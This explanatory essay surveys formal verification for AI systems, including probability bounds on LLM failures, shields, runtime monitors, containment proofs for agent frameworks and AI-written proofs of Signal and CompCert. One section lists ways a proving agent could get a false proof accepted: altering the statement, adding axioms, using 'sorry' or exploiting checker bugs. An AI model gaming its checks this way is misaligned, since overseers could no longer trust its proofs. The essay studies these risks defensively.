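The main difficulty is that "harmful output" has no agreed formula over tokens, and faster computers would not remove it. Suppose the reasoner writes to a maintenance worker, "The pipe is isolated, you can go in." The message is helpful if the valve is shut, but it could kill the worker if the valve is open. The tokens are the same either way, so no function of the tokens alone can distinguish the two cases. A formula could include the valve's position, but someone would also have to add every other fact that might make a sentence dangerous.

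In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers that stand in for its meaning. A small network with 128 hidden units then classifies the sentence from those numbers, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The verifier draws a box around the numbers for a sentence and its computer-generated paraphrases, then tries to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. But the proofs do not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

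It is usually impossible to prove that a language model will never break a rule, even a precise one. In the standard design, the model gives every token a probability above zero, and the program running it picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. Any given text therefore has some chance of appearing, however small, including a request to open the valve at the wrong moment. Operators can avoid this by always taking the most likely token, but they would then need a proof that covers every possible prompt. So most work on language models tries to bound how often failures occur.

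### Bounds on the probability of failure

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents the most rigorous of these methods, which works on one prompt at a time. The method needs an oracle, a fixed program that reads a complete response and passes or fails it.

1. Begin with an empty response. Nothing is known yet, so the probability of passing lies between 0 and 1.
2. Take the most probable response not yet dealt with. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add all the longer responses to the list.
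3. If it is finished, give it to the oracle.
4. The lower bound is the total probability of the responses that have passed. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed.

Suppose responses with a total probability of 0.70 have passed and others totalling 0.12 have failed. The remaining 0.18 has not been checked, so the probability of passing is between 0.70 and 0.88. These bounds are certain, unlike an estimate from random samples, and they hold whenever the user stops checking.

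Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They called a prompt risky if the response had more than a 10% chance of failing, and safe otherwise. On 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, BEAVER proved that Llama 3.3 70B was risky on 279 and safe on one, with 20 undecided. A sampling method limited to the same number of model runs per prompt established only 34 as risky. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

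The guarantee holds for the exact weights, the exact prompt, one way of choosing tokens at random, and responses of at most 32 tokens. Longer responses take much more computation to verify, because the number of possible continuations grows with length. The toxicity oracle, Detoxify, is itself a neural network, so the theorem is about Detoxify's scores. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification" and that their results are relative to the chosen oracle. A prompt can also fail one time in ten and still count as safe. Users can set a stricter threshold, but at a waterworks even one failure in a thousand might be too many.

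They also looked at models that write out their reasoning before answering. In one experiment, when the reasoning included draft code that passed a security check, the final answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. Checking the reasoning would have missed the problem in those cases.

Any claim about more than one prompt requires someone to specify how often each prompt occurs. *Lumos* (2025) introduces a programming language in which users describe a distribution of prompts as a graph, and the program draws independent samples from it. The model's results on these samples give a statistical bound on its failure rate. If the true rate is q, the chance of no failures in n independent samples is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 300 samples and no failures, one can be 95% confident that q is below about 1%, since a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than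 95% of the time.

The C3LLM method extends this approach to conversations. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes certificates of this type as bounding the probability of a catastrophic response in a conversation of n turns. In these conversations, the user picks each next question at random from those linked to the current one in a graph of questions. The guarantee assumes that real conversations follow the same graph with the same probabilities, and that whatever judges the responses recognises catastrophic ones.

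Without further assumptions, safety bounds for single turns become useless over a long conversation. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.99 whatever came before, the guarantee for 100 turns is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) obtains better bounds by assuming that conversations fall into a limited number of modes and that safety tends to persist from one turn to the next. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a set of test prompts to bound the failure rate of a model together with its safety filters, at a chosen level of confidence. Someone must again ensure that the test prompts resemble those the system will receive.

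That assumption is the weak point of all the statistical certificates. A prompt that makes the reasoner misbehave may be so rare in the stated distribution that it hardly affects the failure rate, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day. The certificates are more convincing as evidence of danger than of safety. When Wadhwa and colleagues sampled adversarial prompts asking for private email addresses, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in their distribution were risky for every model they tested. That result gives a developer good reason not to release the model, whatever the real distribution is.

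### Proofs from understanding a small network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses such explanations to shorten proofs. Its experiments use one-layer transformers that lack some of the usual parts and are trained to output the largest of a few numbers. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy of such a network, but four numbers from 0 to 63 already make about 17 million possible inputs.

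Suppose researchers believe that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. They can then write a program that calculates from the weights how strongly the network favours larger numbers over smaller ones, and how reliably it copies the number it attends to. The program uses these results to derive a minimum accuracy for the network without running it on every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the program as taking the weights and the explanation and returning this minimum as a worst-case bound. A better explanation gives a higher minimum or a shorter proof. A wrong explanation gives a poor bound but not a false one, so people need to trust only the checking program and the mathematics behind it, not the explanation.

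The result guarantees how often the network is right across a stated set of inputs. It requires a definition of the right answer, which is easy to give for "the largest number" and much harder for "a sensible instruction to the pump".

The method's bounds also weaken as the explanation leaves out more of the network. Trained weights contain many small irregularities with no known pattern. A proof must assume that they all push towards the wrong answer at once, and these assumed errors add up until the bound guarantees very little. *Compact Proofs* identifies this as a key obstacle and suggests that future work might settle for heuristic guarantees about typical cases. Such a guarantee could not rule out a rare input that makes the reasoner request "open" at the wrong time, whereas the proof of R covers this case because it holds whatever the reasoner requests.

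## Proving the software through which the model acts

The waterworks proof treats the reasoner's output as an arbitrary request and covers only the control program that receives it. The same approach works wherever designers can list the kinds of action the software will carry out. They define an action type, the complete set of values the software accepts as actions, and prove that every such value preserves the rule in every state the system can reach. At the waterworks, the type contains "open", "close" and every non-negative dose.

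### Simple backups for complicated controllers

Control engineers worked this way long before language models existed. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a hospital patient who can press a button on an infusion pump to get more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, but the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

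Sha's method puts a simple, verified component around the unverified one. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, and a slow one that has been proved correct. A small verified program lets the fast sorter rearrange the items in a list, but not change, add or delete any. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the fast sorter gets the order wrong or misses its deadline, the slow one sorts the list instead. The final output is correct no matter what does the fast sorting, and Sha notes that it could even be a person.

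It is easy to check whether a list is in order, but there may be no way to check whether a steering command is the right one. For such cases, Sha recommends the simplex architecture, which uses an easier test. It allows a command only if a simple backup controller could still keep the system stable afterwards. The Boeing 777 similarly pairs a complex normal flight controller with a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

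*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the test precisely. A set of safe states is recoverable if the backup controller keeps the system in the set forever, whichever state in the set it starts from. Membership in the set is therefore an inductive invariant of the system under the backup controller. A common rule is to shrink the set by the furthest the system could move in one time step, and to switch to the backup as soon as the state leaves the smaller set.

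In the usual design, engineers verify both the backup controller and the switch. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks during operation can replace the advance proof about the backup, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

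The waterworks doesn't need a backup controller to maintain R, because refusing a request can never break the rule. An aircraft can't just do nothing, so it needs a backup that flies it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

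### Shields that plan ahead

The guard for R has to look only one step ahead, but other rules require more planning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

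A guard that blocked "open" only when the tank was full would act too late. If the valve opened at 95 litres, up to 6 litres could flow in before it was allowed to close, and the tank would overflow. In whole litres, the highest safe level for opening is 93, since 93 + 6 = 99. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again, so the lowest safe level for closing is 4.

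Alshiekh and colleagues wrote software that works out such limits. It treats the problem as a game in which the system chooses actions and the environment responds in any way that a simple model of the tank allows. The software finds every state from which the system can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The resulting program, called a shield, permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states. The game for the tank had 602 states, and the software produced the shield in less than a second.

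A shield can give a learning program a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the program choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the safety rule and interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the environment model and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation that nobody could prevent. A shield that blocked every action would enforce the rule but interfere more than necessary.

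Both results depend on the model of the environment. If the inflow ever exceeded 2 litres a second, the tank might overflow even though the shield worked exactly as proved. In the mathematical game, the system automatically wins once the environment does something the model rules out. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, likewise note that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment.

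### Checking the model during operation

Software can test some of these assumptions while the system runs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) begin with a proof that a controller is safe if the physical system obeys certain equations. From this proof they derive two monitors, each with its own proof of correctness. The controller monitor checks whether the safety proof covers a proposed action. The model monitor checks whether the last observed change was consistent with the equations. They prove that if the equations are accurate, a learning program restricted by these monitors reaches only safe states, even during training.

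They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another and can brake, accelerate or keep its speed relative to that car. They trained one program by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and another by Q-learning with the monitors. After 100,000 training steps, they ran both programs from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those in which even full braking would not prevent a crash.

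| Outcome | Ordinary Q-learning | With monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 10,492 | 0 |
| Fell too far behind | 2,284 | 12,375 |
| Followed steadily | 72 | 473 |

The monitored program never crashed, but it lost track of the car ahead in 96% of cases. The theorem guarantees only that the cars don't collide, a condition that a driver who always brakes too much also meets. Even so, the monitored program followed steadily from more than six times as many starting states as the ordinary one.

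Fulton and Platzer then broke the assumption by giving the simulation a 5% chance of shifting the cars' relative position by two units. The monitored program crashed from five starting states and the ordinary one from 10,561. The theorem no longer applied, so the monitored program's low crash count is an experimental result that might not hold for larger errors.

When the model monitor detects a mismatch, the method lets the learning program take any action, because the proof no longer shows which actions are safe. This makes sense for a car in a simulation, but the operators of a waterworks would probably prefer the guard to block "open" commands until someone found out what was wrong.

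The proofs also cover unlikely events. In *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), Fulton and Platzer point out that a disturbance with a 5% chance may well happen at some point during a long drive, so a proof can't ignore it. The same applies to a reasoner that makes thousands of requests a day.

### An oracle that can return anything

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this approach to agent frameworks. An agent framework is the program that connects a language model to files, tools and networks. It sends prompts to the model and carries out the actions requested in the replies. The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represents the language model as a procedure with a declared output type but no code. The declared type is the only information Dafny has about the procedure, so it accepts a proof only if the proof holds for every value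 of that type. Verification researchers call such an unconstrained value "havoc", and the empty procedure is a havoc oracle.

The proof uses a small abstract model of the framework, in which the policy is easy to state and prove, and a detailed model of what the code does. It then shows that the detailed model refines the abstract one, which means that the abstract model can match every step of the detailed one, so the policy also holds for the detailed model.

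At the waterworks, the abstract model could record the chlorine level in mg/L and whether the valve is open. The code might store the level in µg/L and the valve position as 0 or 1, and keep a log of requests. A state of the code matches an abstract state if the level and valve position agree after conversion. The log doesn't affect the match because it has no counterpart in the abstract model.

A boundary event is an effect that crosses from the software to the outside, such as the valve opening. When the framework rejects an action, the model records an event with no effect. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is a condition on a single step, where s is the state before the step, a is the action requested, e is the event and s′ is the state afterwards. For the chlorine rule, Π is true if the valve is closed in s′ or the level in s′ is at most 4.

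We write Πᴹ for the abstract model's policy and Πᴵ for the implementation's policy, as the detailed model describes it. The implementation refines the abstract model if it meets three conditions.

1. The two initial states match.
2. Suppose that abstract state m matches state s, and that action a can take the implementation from s to s′ with event e. Then the same action can take the abstract model from m to some state m′ with some event f, where m′ matches s′ and f matches e.
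3. For any two steps matched in this way, if Πᴹ(m, a, f, m′) is true, then Πᴵ(s, a, e, s′) is true.

The soundness theorem assumes that the implementation refines the abstract model, and that the abstract model satisfies Πᴹ at every step for every sequence of actions. It concludes that for any sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … that an AI might choose, every resulting run of the implementation satisfies

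Πᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) for every i ≥ 0.

The proof is short. Take any run of the implementation. The initial states match, and condition 2 supplies a matching abstract step for each step of the run, so by induction there is an abstract run with the same actions. Πᴹ holds throughout that run because it holds for every sequence of actions. Condition 3 then gives Πᴵ at every step of the original run. ∎

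Most of the work is proving that a particular implementation meets condition 2, because this requires an argument for every kind of step the code can take. Dafny checks these arguments and the theorem itself.

The theorem concerns events in the model. To apply it to a deployed agent, one must also assume what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity: every external effect available to the agent passes through the modelled interface. Dafny can't check this assumption, because it concerns the whole computer running the framework, so someone has to establish it by other means. Moon and Varshney recommend also running the framework in a sandbox, an isolated environment enforced by the operating system.

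The trusted base also includes the policy, the definition of which states and events match, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the language model's text into a value of the action type. The formal model omits timing, hardware faults and programs running at the same time. The language model is not in the trusted base, so the theorem also holds for a more capable one.

Katz and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks for aircraft that hold for every input in a stated range. Moon and Varshney's claim that no method applied to the AI itself can give a guarantee covering every case is therefore too broad, though it fairly describes what people can currently prove about large language models.

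### The PocketFlow test

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow agent is a graph of tasks, and the action each task produces determines which task runs next. The verified interface has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, use only approved tools, and take at most a fixed number of steps.

In an automated pipeline, two Claude models wrote the specification, the models of the framework and the proofs. An AI that can see the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code already does, which would make the proof worthless. To prevent this, the pipeline can hide the code while the AI writes the safety property. Each specification must also pass three checks before the final proof attempt.

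- Dafny can read it and finds no type errors within 30 seconds.
- The proof fails if the pipeline removes nearly all of the inductive invariant. If it still succeeded, the specification would be demanding too little.
- The proof fails if a language model inserts a plausible modelling error.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times on two agents, with and without hiding the code. Every specification passed the checks, and Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. They also gave the compiled program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

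One of the accepted specifications nevertheless contained a safety clause that restricted nothing. The second agent looks up documents and should read only those on an approved list. The specification template had no place for documents, but it did have a list of tool calls and a list of approved tools. When the AI could not see the code, it treated reading a document as a tool call, so the clause "every tool call is on the approved list" restricted which documents the agent could read. When the AI could see the code, it recognised that documents were not tools and left the list of tool calls empty, which made the clause vacuously true.

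Something similar could happen at the waterworks if the operators installed a new valve but the model still tracked the old one, which was now permanently shut. A proof that the chlorine level is at most 4 whenever the old valve is open would be valid, but it would guarantee nothing about the water reaching the town.

The three checks missed the problem because they test a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose another check, which would confirm that each safety clause applies to something that can happen in the model. This would catch an empty list, but not a policy that left out an important rule. The version written without access to the code has a smaller problem, because a reader has to know that "tool call" means "document".

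The experiment had two agents and four runs, too few to estimate how often such failures happen. But in this example, a specification passed every automatic check in the pipeline and still failed to protect what its designers cared about.

### What other agent systems prove

Several other systems restrict what agents do, but they differ in what they prove. Moon and Varshney compare their work with three such systems from 2025. They describe AgentSpec as monitoring agents with rules written in a specialised language, VeriGuard as verifying generated policy code, and CaMeL as an interpreter that controls information flow. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), VeriGuard uses the verified policy to monitor the running agent. A proof about policy code doesn't by itself show that the surrounding framework applies the policy to every action.

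Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) say in *PerMIT* that CaMeL left formal verification to future work. Their own system protects an agent's long-term memory, where text from a web page or a tool might influence the agent weeks later. PerMIT trusts only what the user types and what somebody has approved at a confirmation screen. They prove two theorems that hold whatever strategy the agent follows.

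The first theorem covers the values that an agent passes to sensitive tools. The user must have typed each value or approved it in exactly that form for that tool. If the dosing pump were such a tool, a dose taken from a web page could reach it only after an operator had approved that number. The approval would record who authorised the number but would not show that the dose was right.

The second theorem compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂. They start from the same trusted information and have the same user input, random choices and timing, but their untrusted content may differ. If D(ρ) is everything shown on the confirmation display, including the decisions made there, and B(ρ) is the agent's behaviour, then

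D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) implies B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂).

Untrusted content can therefore affect the agent only through what appears on the display. This guarantee concerns pairs of runs, so no single run can violate it, and it is therefore not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. Jiang and colleagues checked the single-user core of both theorems in the proof assistant Lean 4, but not their further results about memory that many users share.

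*Tether* (2026) has a proof much closer to the one for the waterworks. It shows by induction that a written policy preserves seven safety invariants over any sequence of permitted actions, however long. A language model tries to write the proof, and Lean checks it.

*Soteria* (2026) combines proofs about an agent's plan with checks while the agent carries it out. One of its rules requires a refund amount to depend on data from an earlier look-up of the reservation. A language model translates the written policy into formal rules, and people then check clause by clause that every enforceable rule about changing data has a formal counterpart. This manual check could catch the kind of omission that went unnoticed in the PocketFlow test.

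### What a rule at the boundary can express

The strength of these guarantees depends on how narrow the interface is. The waterworks guard accepts three kinds of request, and a short formula describes the effect of each. Every additional kind of action needs its own cases in the proof, and Moon and Varshney have not yet tried their method on an interface with dozens of kinds of action. If a single action could run any program with full access to the plant, the policy would have to describe the effects of arbitrary programs, and the undecidability results would apply again.

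A rule can also only refer to what the software records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested formal monitors on recorded agent behaviour from existing security benchmarks. Its main finding is that the monitors' value depends as much on what the records contain as on what the specification language can express. For example, no monitor could check R using a log of requests that left out the chlorine level.

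Truthfulness and manipulation are harder to deal with, because they depend on what a message means and how it affects the reader. Moon and Varshney exclude both from their method, which covers only conditions on actions, their arguments, events and the recorded state. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by narrowing the interface. For example, they could replace free-text messages to maintenance workers with a fixed notice, "pipe isolated", and have the guard send it only when the valve is closed. The proof could then cover the notice, since the valve position is part of the state. But the reasoner could no longer explain an unusual fault in its own words. If the designers added a comment box for this, the proof would not cover what the reasoner wrote in it.

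## Proofs written by AI and what people still have to check

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years because people had to write it. In an online discussion of AI safety in 2011, one participant suggested giving such work to an AI that nobody has to trust. People would first build an AI that writes proofs of mathematical statements given in a simple formal notation, and isolate it so that only a proof checker ever reads its output. They would then use it to prove that the code of another, more useful AI has the properties they want.

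Another participant objected that nobody had proved the correctness of a program nearly as complex as an AI would be, and that a proof might not cover every case people care about. AI systems can now write millions of lines of proof about real software in a few weeks, so the amount of work is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2011. People still have to decide what to prove and check that the formal statement matches what they decided.

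### Why a checked proof needs no trust in its author

Every line of a formal proof is an assumption, a definition, or a statement that follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. In the waterworks proof, the case where the valve is open during a dose might look like this.

1. The guard passed "dose d" while the valve was open. (assumption)
2. If the guard passes "dose d" while the valve is open, then c + d is at most 4. (definition of the guard)
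3. c + d is at most 4. (from 1 and 2)
4. The new level is c + d. (definition of a dose)
5. The new level is at most 4. (from 3 and 4)

To check line 3, the checker matches lines 1 and 2 against the rule "from A, and from 'if A then B', conclude B". This only involves comparing symbols, so it takes no judgement. If the author had written "at most 3" in line 5, no rule would fit and the checker would reject the proof. The checker applies the same rules whether the author is a mathematician, a language model that is guessing, or an AI trying to mislead people. If it works properly, none of them can get an invalid proof accepted. Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one, which may require a very long search.

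However, if the AI also writes the program, it can choose any program for which the statement is true, including one that does things nobody asked for. For example, a control program could satisfy R and also email the operators' passwords to a stranger.

The isolation in the 2011 proposal addresses a separate danger, that the AI might influence people through what it writes. The 2026 projects are less strict about this, since people direct the AI agents and read some of their output.

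### The proof of Signal's encryption

In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and Google used AI agents to prove security properties of libsignal. Libsignal is the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages.

An agent guided by people wrote the specifications in Lean, a proof assistant with a built-in proof checker called the kernel. The project also needed a formal definition of what each instruction does in AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit Arm processors. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if the kernel verified it against the approved specification. Because the theorems are about the compiled machine code, users don't have to trust the compiler, which the original seL4 proof required.

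The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which Tom's Hardware, in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, divides into 1.2 million on the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million on the machine code. But the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the total as "over three million". People still have to trust the specifications and processor description that the proofs rest on, which are about 26,000 lines long. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but about three times the length of seL4's C code.

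The theorems cover the handshake that starts a conversation and the procedure that keeps changing the keys afterwards. One of the properties, forward secrecy, means that an attacker who steals a phone's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. Another, post-compromise security, means that the conversation can become private again after such a theft, once the phones have exchanged new keys. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

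EconoTimes describes the limits of the guarantees in *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The team verified a small command-line program linked with libsignal, used for one-to-one conversations, but not the rest of the library or how keys are generated. A phone that generated predictable keys could therefore expose every message without contradicting any of the theorems. Most of the proofs also assume that the basic cryptographic operations are secure and that the attacker has no quantum computer. A separate proof, in a simplified model of cryptography, shows that the handshake stays secret even from a future quantum attacker. Tom's Hardware adds that the proof probably wouldn't catch extra code that copied the messages inside an app.

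The work took four weeks, but the researchers acknowledged that earlier verification of smaller parts of the code had given them an advantage, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). Google declined to say how much the project cost, so outsiders cannot compare its cost with that of 20 person-years.

### Other programs and benchmarks

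One expert and many AI agents have also moved the verified C compiler CompCert from Coq (now Rocq) to Lean. The original has 149,038 lines of code and proofs, and *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the move took about six weeks. Agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and other agents compared the translations with the original. After this check, the agents wrote most of the proofs. Lean eventually accepted proofs of all 4,908 statements on the project's list. The expert intervened 1,071 times, mostly to organise the work, and gave technical direction in only three cases.

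The agents had the original proofs as a guide but could not simply copy them, because Rocq and Lean differ in their logic, libraries and proof commands. Agents have also proved properties of code that had no earlier proof to follow. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 theorems about parts of a data-compression library. The work proved that the code uses memory safely under stated conditions, and it exposed a case in which the C language leaves the program's behaviour undefined.

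AI systems are quickly approaching perfect scores on benchmarks for this kind of work. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system built around a commercial language model without further training. EasyProver proved or refuted 597 of 600 statements in NTP4VC, an industrial benchmark, and all 189 tasks in VERINA, another set of code problems.

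They then made a harder test called AEGIS. One AI agent writes solutions to programming puzzles in the language Rust, a tool translates them into Lean, and another agent writes statements about them. EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements, with a 30-minute limit for each. AEGIS includes deliberately false statements, so even a perfect prover might not be able to prove the whole sample.

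Translated code is harder partly because computers store numbers in a fixed amount of space. Suppose the waterworks guard stores the chlorine level in µg/L as a 16-bit number, which can be at most 65,535. The level is 3,500 and the reasoner requests a dose of 62,036. The sum is 65,536, but if the program stores it in another 16-bit number without checking for overflow, it becomes 0. The guard compares 0 with the limit of 4,000 and allows a dose of 62 mg/L. The six-case proof used ordinary arithmetic, where this cannot happen, so a proof about the actual code also has to show that no sum gets too large.

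Other systems write the program as well as the proof. In *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026), a coordinating agent reads reports from several provers about why their attempts failed. If a checked counterexample shows that the program is at fault, the coordinator sends the counterexample to the agent that wrote the code, which repairs the program without changing the specification. The system solved 76 of 77 problems in AlgoVeri, a benchmark for verified code, compared with 65 for the best earlier published result.

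### Ways to get a false proof accepted

An agent under pressure to finish a proof may change the problem instead. At the waterworks, it could replace the limit of 4 in R with 40. It could also leave R unchanged and redefine "open" so that no state counts as open, or add an axiom that c is never above 4. In the last two cases, R would have a valid proof even for a guard that let everything through. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof and lets the rest of the file compile.

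In *ProsaBuddy* (2026), agents write proofs about whether real-time software meets its deadlines. The system does not accept successful compilation as evidence of a proof, so a separate audit confirms that the statement is unchanged and that the agent has proved it. The audit runs in its own process, where the agent cannot affect it. The developers say they have not formally verified the audit itself.

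EasyProver freezes the file up to and including the theorem statement, so the agent can change only the proof. Lean Comparator then rechecks the finished file with a copy of Lean that the agent cannot alter, and rejects placeholders and any axiom not on an approved list. Wang and colleagues similarly examined 75,348 declarations in their finished compiler and found no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

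Errors in the proof checker are especially dangerous because they could undermine every proof at once. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a bug that made the checker accept a proof of 0 = 1 would let a prover establish any statement. An AI that tries millions of proofs is more likely than a person to stumble on such a bug, and if its training rewards accepted proofs, it may learn to exploit it.

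Keeping the checker small makes its errors easier to find. A second, independently written checker also helps, because a false proof would have to get past both. The developers of HOL Zero, a proof checker designed to be small, offered $100 to anyone who could use it to prove something false. The reward is a sensible precaution, but it provides little evidence of whether the checker would withstand an attacker with far more than $100 to gain.

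### Whether the statement says what people meant

These safeguards protect a statement that somebody has already approved, but the statement can be wrong. Suppose the code stores the chlorine level, c, in mg/L, and someone writes the limit as 4,000, thinking of µg/L. A prover can then produce a valid proof that the valve is open only when c is at most 4,000, which is a thousand times the intended limit.

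A statement can also be true but too weak. "Whenever the valve opens, c is at most 4" sounds much like R, but it holds even for the faulty guard that checks the chlorine only on opening. Li and colleagues address a similar gap by having an agent test each program before the provers start. The agent rejects code that gives correct answers but ignores the requested algorithm or runs too slowly, faults that the formal specification may not rule out.

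The first audit in the CompCert4Lean project found that the translation had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which has a trivial proof and no content. The files had compiled without any sign of trouble. Without the audit, Lean would have accepted proofs of all 1,091, and the compiler would have seemed to have guarantees it lacked.

A specification can be tested by mutation, which means changing the program on purpose and seeing whether the proof still works. Suppose a tester removes "+ d" from the guard's check on doses, so that any dose passes as long as c is already at most 4. R now fails, as it should. The weaker statement about the moment of opening can still be proved, which shows that that statement does not ensure that the water is safe afterwards.

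Some changes leave the proof intact without revealing a fault. For example, replacing "at most 4" with "less than 4" makes the guard slightly stricter, and R still holds. A person has to look at such cases. Mutation also tests only what the program already does, so it would not reveal that the operators forgot to mention workers inside the pipe. A check of this kind missed the empty safety clause in the PocketFlow test.

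Chaudhuri and colleagues instead took two real bugs that Signal's developers had fixed long before and put them back into test versions of the program. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the system produced a checked proof that each altered version was insecure. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a failed search for a proof of security, which could simply mean that the agents weren't good enough. But two bugs are a small sample, and because both were already known, they provide little evidence about kinds of mistake that nobody has thought of.

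AEGIS tests statements by trying to prove their opposites. Its specification agent must write some properties it expects to be true and others it expects to be false, such as a limit that is off by one. If EasyProver refutes a statement the agent expected to be true, the agent has misunderstood the program or the program has a bug. If EasyProver proves the statement, the program and the statement agree, but both may still differ from what people wanted.

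All these tests leave some work to human readers. ETV Bharat reports that experts reviewed every specification in the Signal project, and that the agents flagged roughly 1% of the code base for closer human review. Lean would catch a faulty proof even if the agents failed to flag it, but it would not catch a mistaken definition, so the experts' review of the specifications matters more than the review of the flagged code.

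AI agents can do part of the reviewing when they have something reliable to compare with. Agents found the 1,091 empty statements by reading the translation alongside the original. Wang and colleagues also ran both compilers on 18,807 programs, and the two produced identical intermediate code each time. Wang and colleagues say that the match between the two developments rests on evidence of this kind, since nobody has proved it. Most new software, however, has no verified original to compare with.

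Swarat Chaudhuri of Google DeepMind told Wired, according to Infobae, that people review the work at key points and that the team does not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs unchecked. One danger is that an AI rewarded for finished proofs could set itself easy goals. AEGIS reduces this risk by having a separate agent write each statement before the prover sees it, so the prover cannot choose an easier problem. However, if both agents run on similar models, they may misread the original request in the same way.

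The Signal project suggests that this still leaves people with a lot of work. According to Tom's Hardware, its researchers said that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that most of their effort went into specifications.

### What cheap proofs change

Some people expect AI to become much easier to control once proofs are easy to produce. *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* (2026), a summary of a talk by a principal at the research company Galois, argues that people could oversee AI systems without trusting them. The systems would work in ways that nobody can follow, but each result would come with a proof that Lean's kernel could check.

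The opposing view is that the difficulty of writing proofs was never the main obstacle. The waterworks partly supports this view, because people can prove its rules by hand, and a faster prover would not improve N or supply the missing formula for a harmful sentence.

But a guard depends more on the software around it than this view implies. The proof of R provides little protection if the reasoner can get into the operating system and move the valve without sending a request, which is the kind of bypass that Moon and Varshney's sandbox is meant to prevent. People can state the rules for operating systems and sandboxes fairly precisely, such as which files a process may read. But these programs are large, and the effort needed to prove that they follow their rules has been a serious obstacle.

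Specifications are also easier to test when proofs take little human effort. An operator who doubted a rule could ask for proofs of a hundred statements that should follow from it, such as that the guard passes "open" when c is 3, and look into any that turned out to be false. Few projects could have put in the work this would have taken with seL4's methods.

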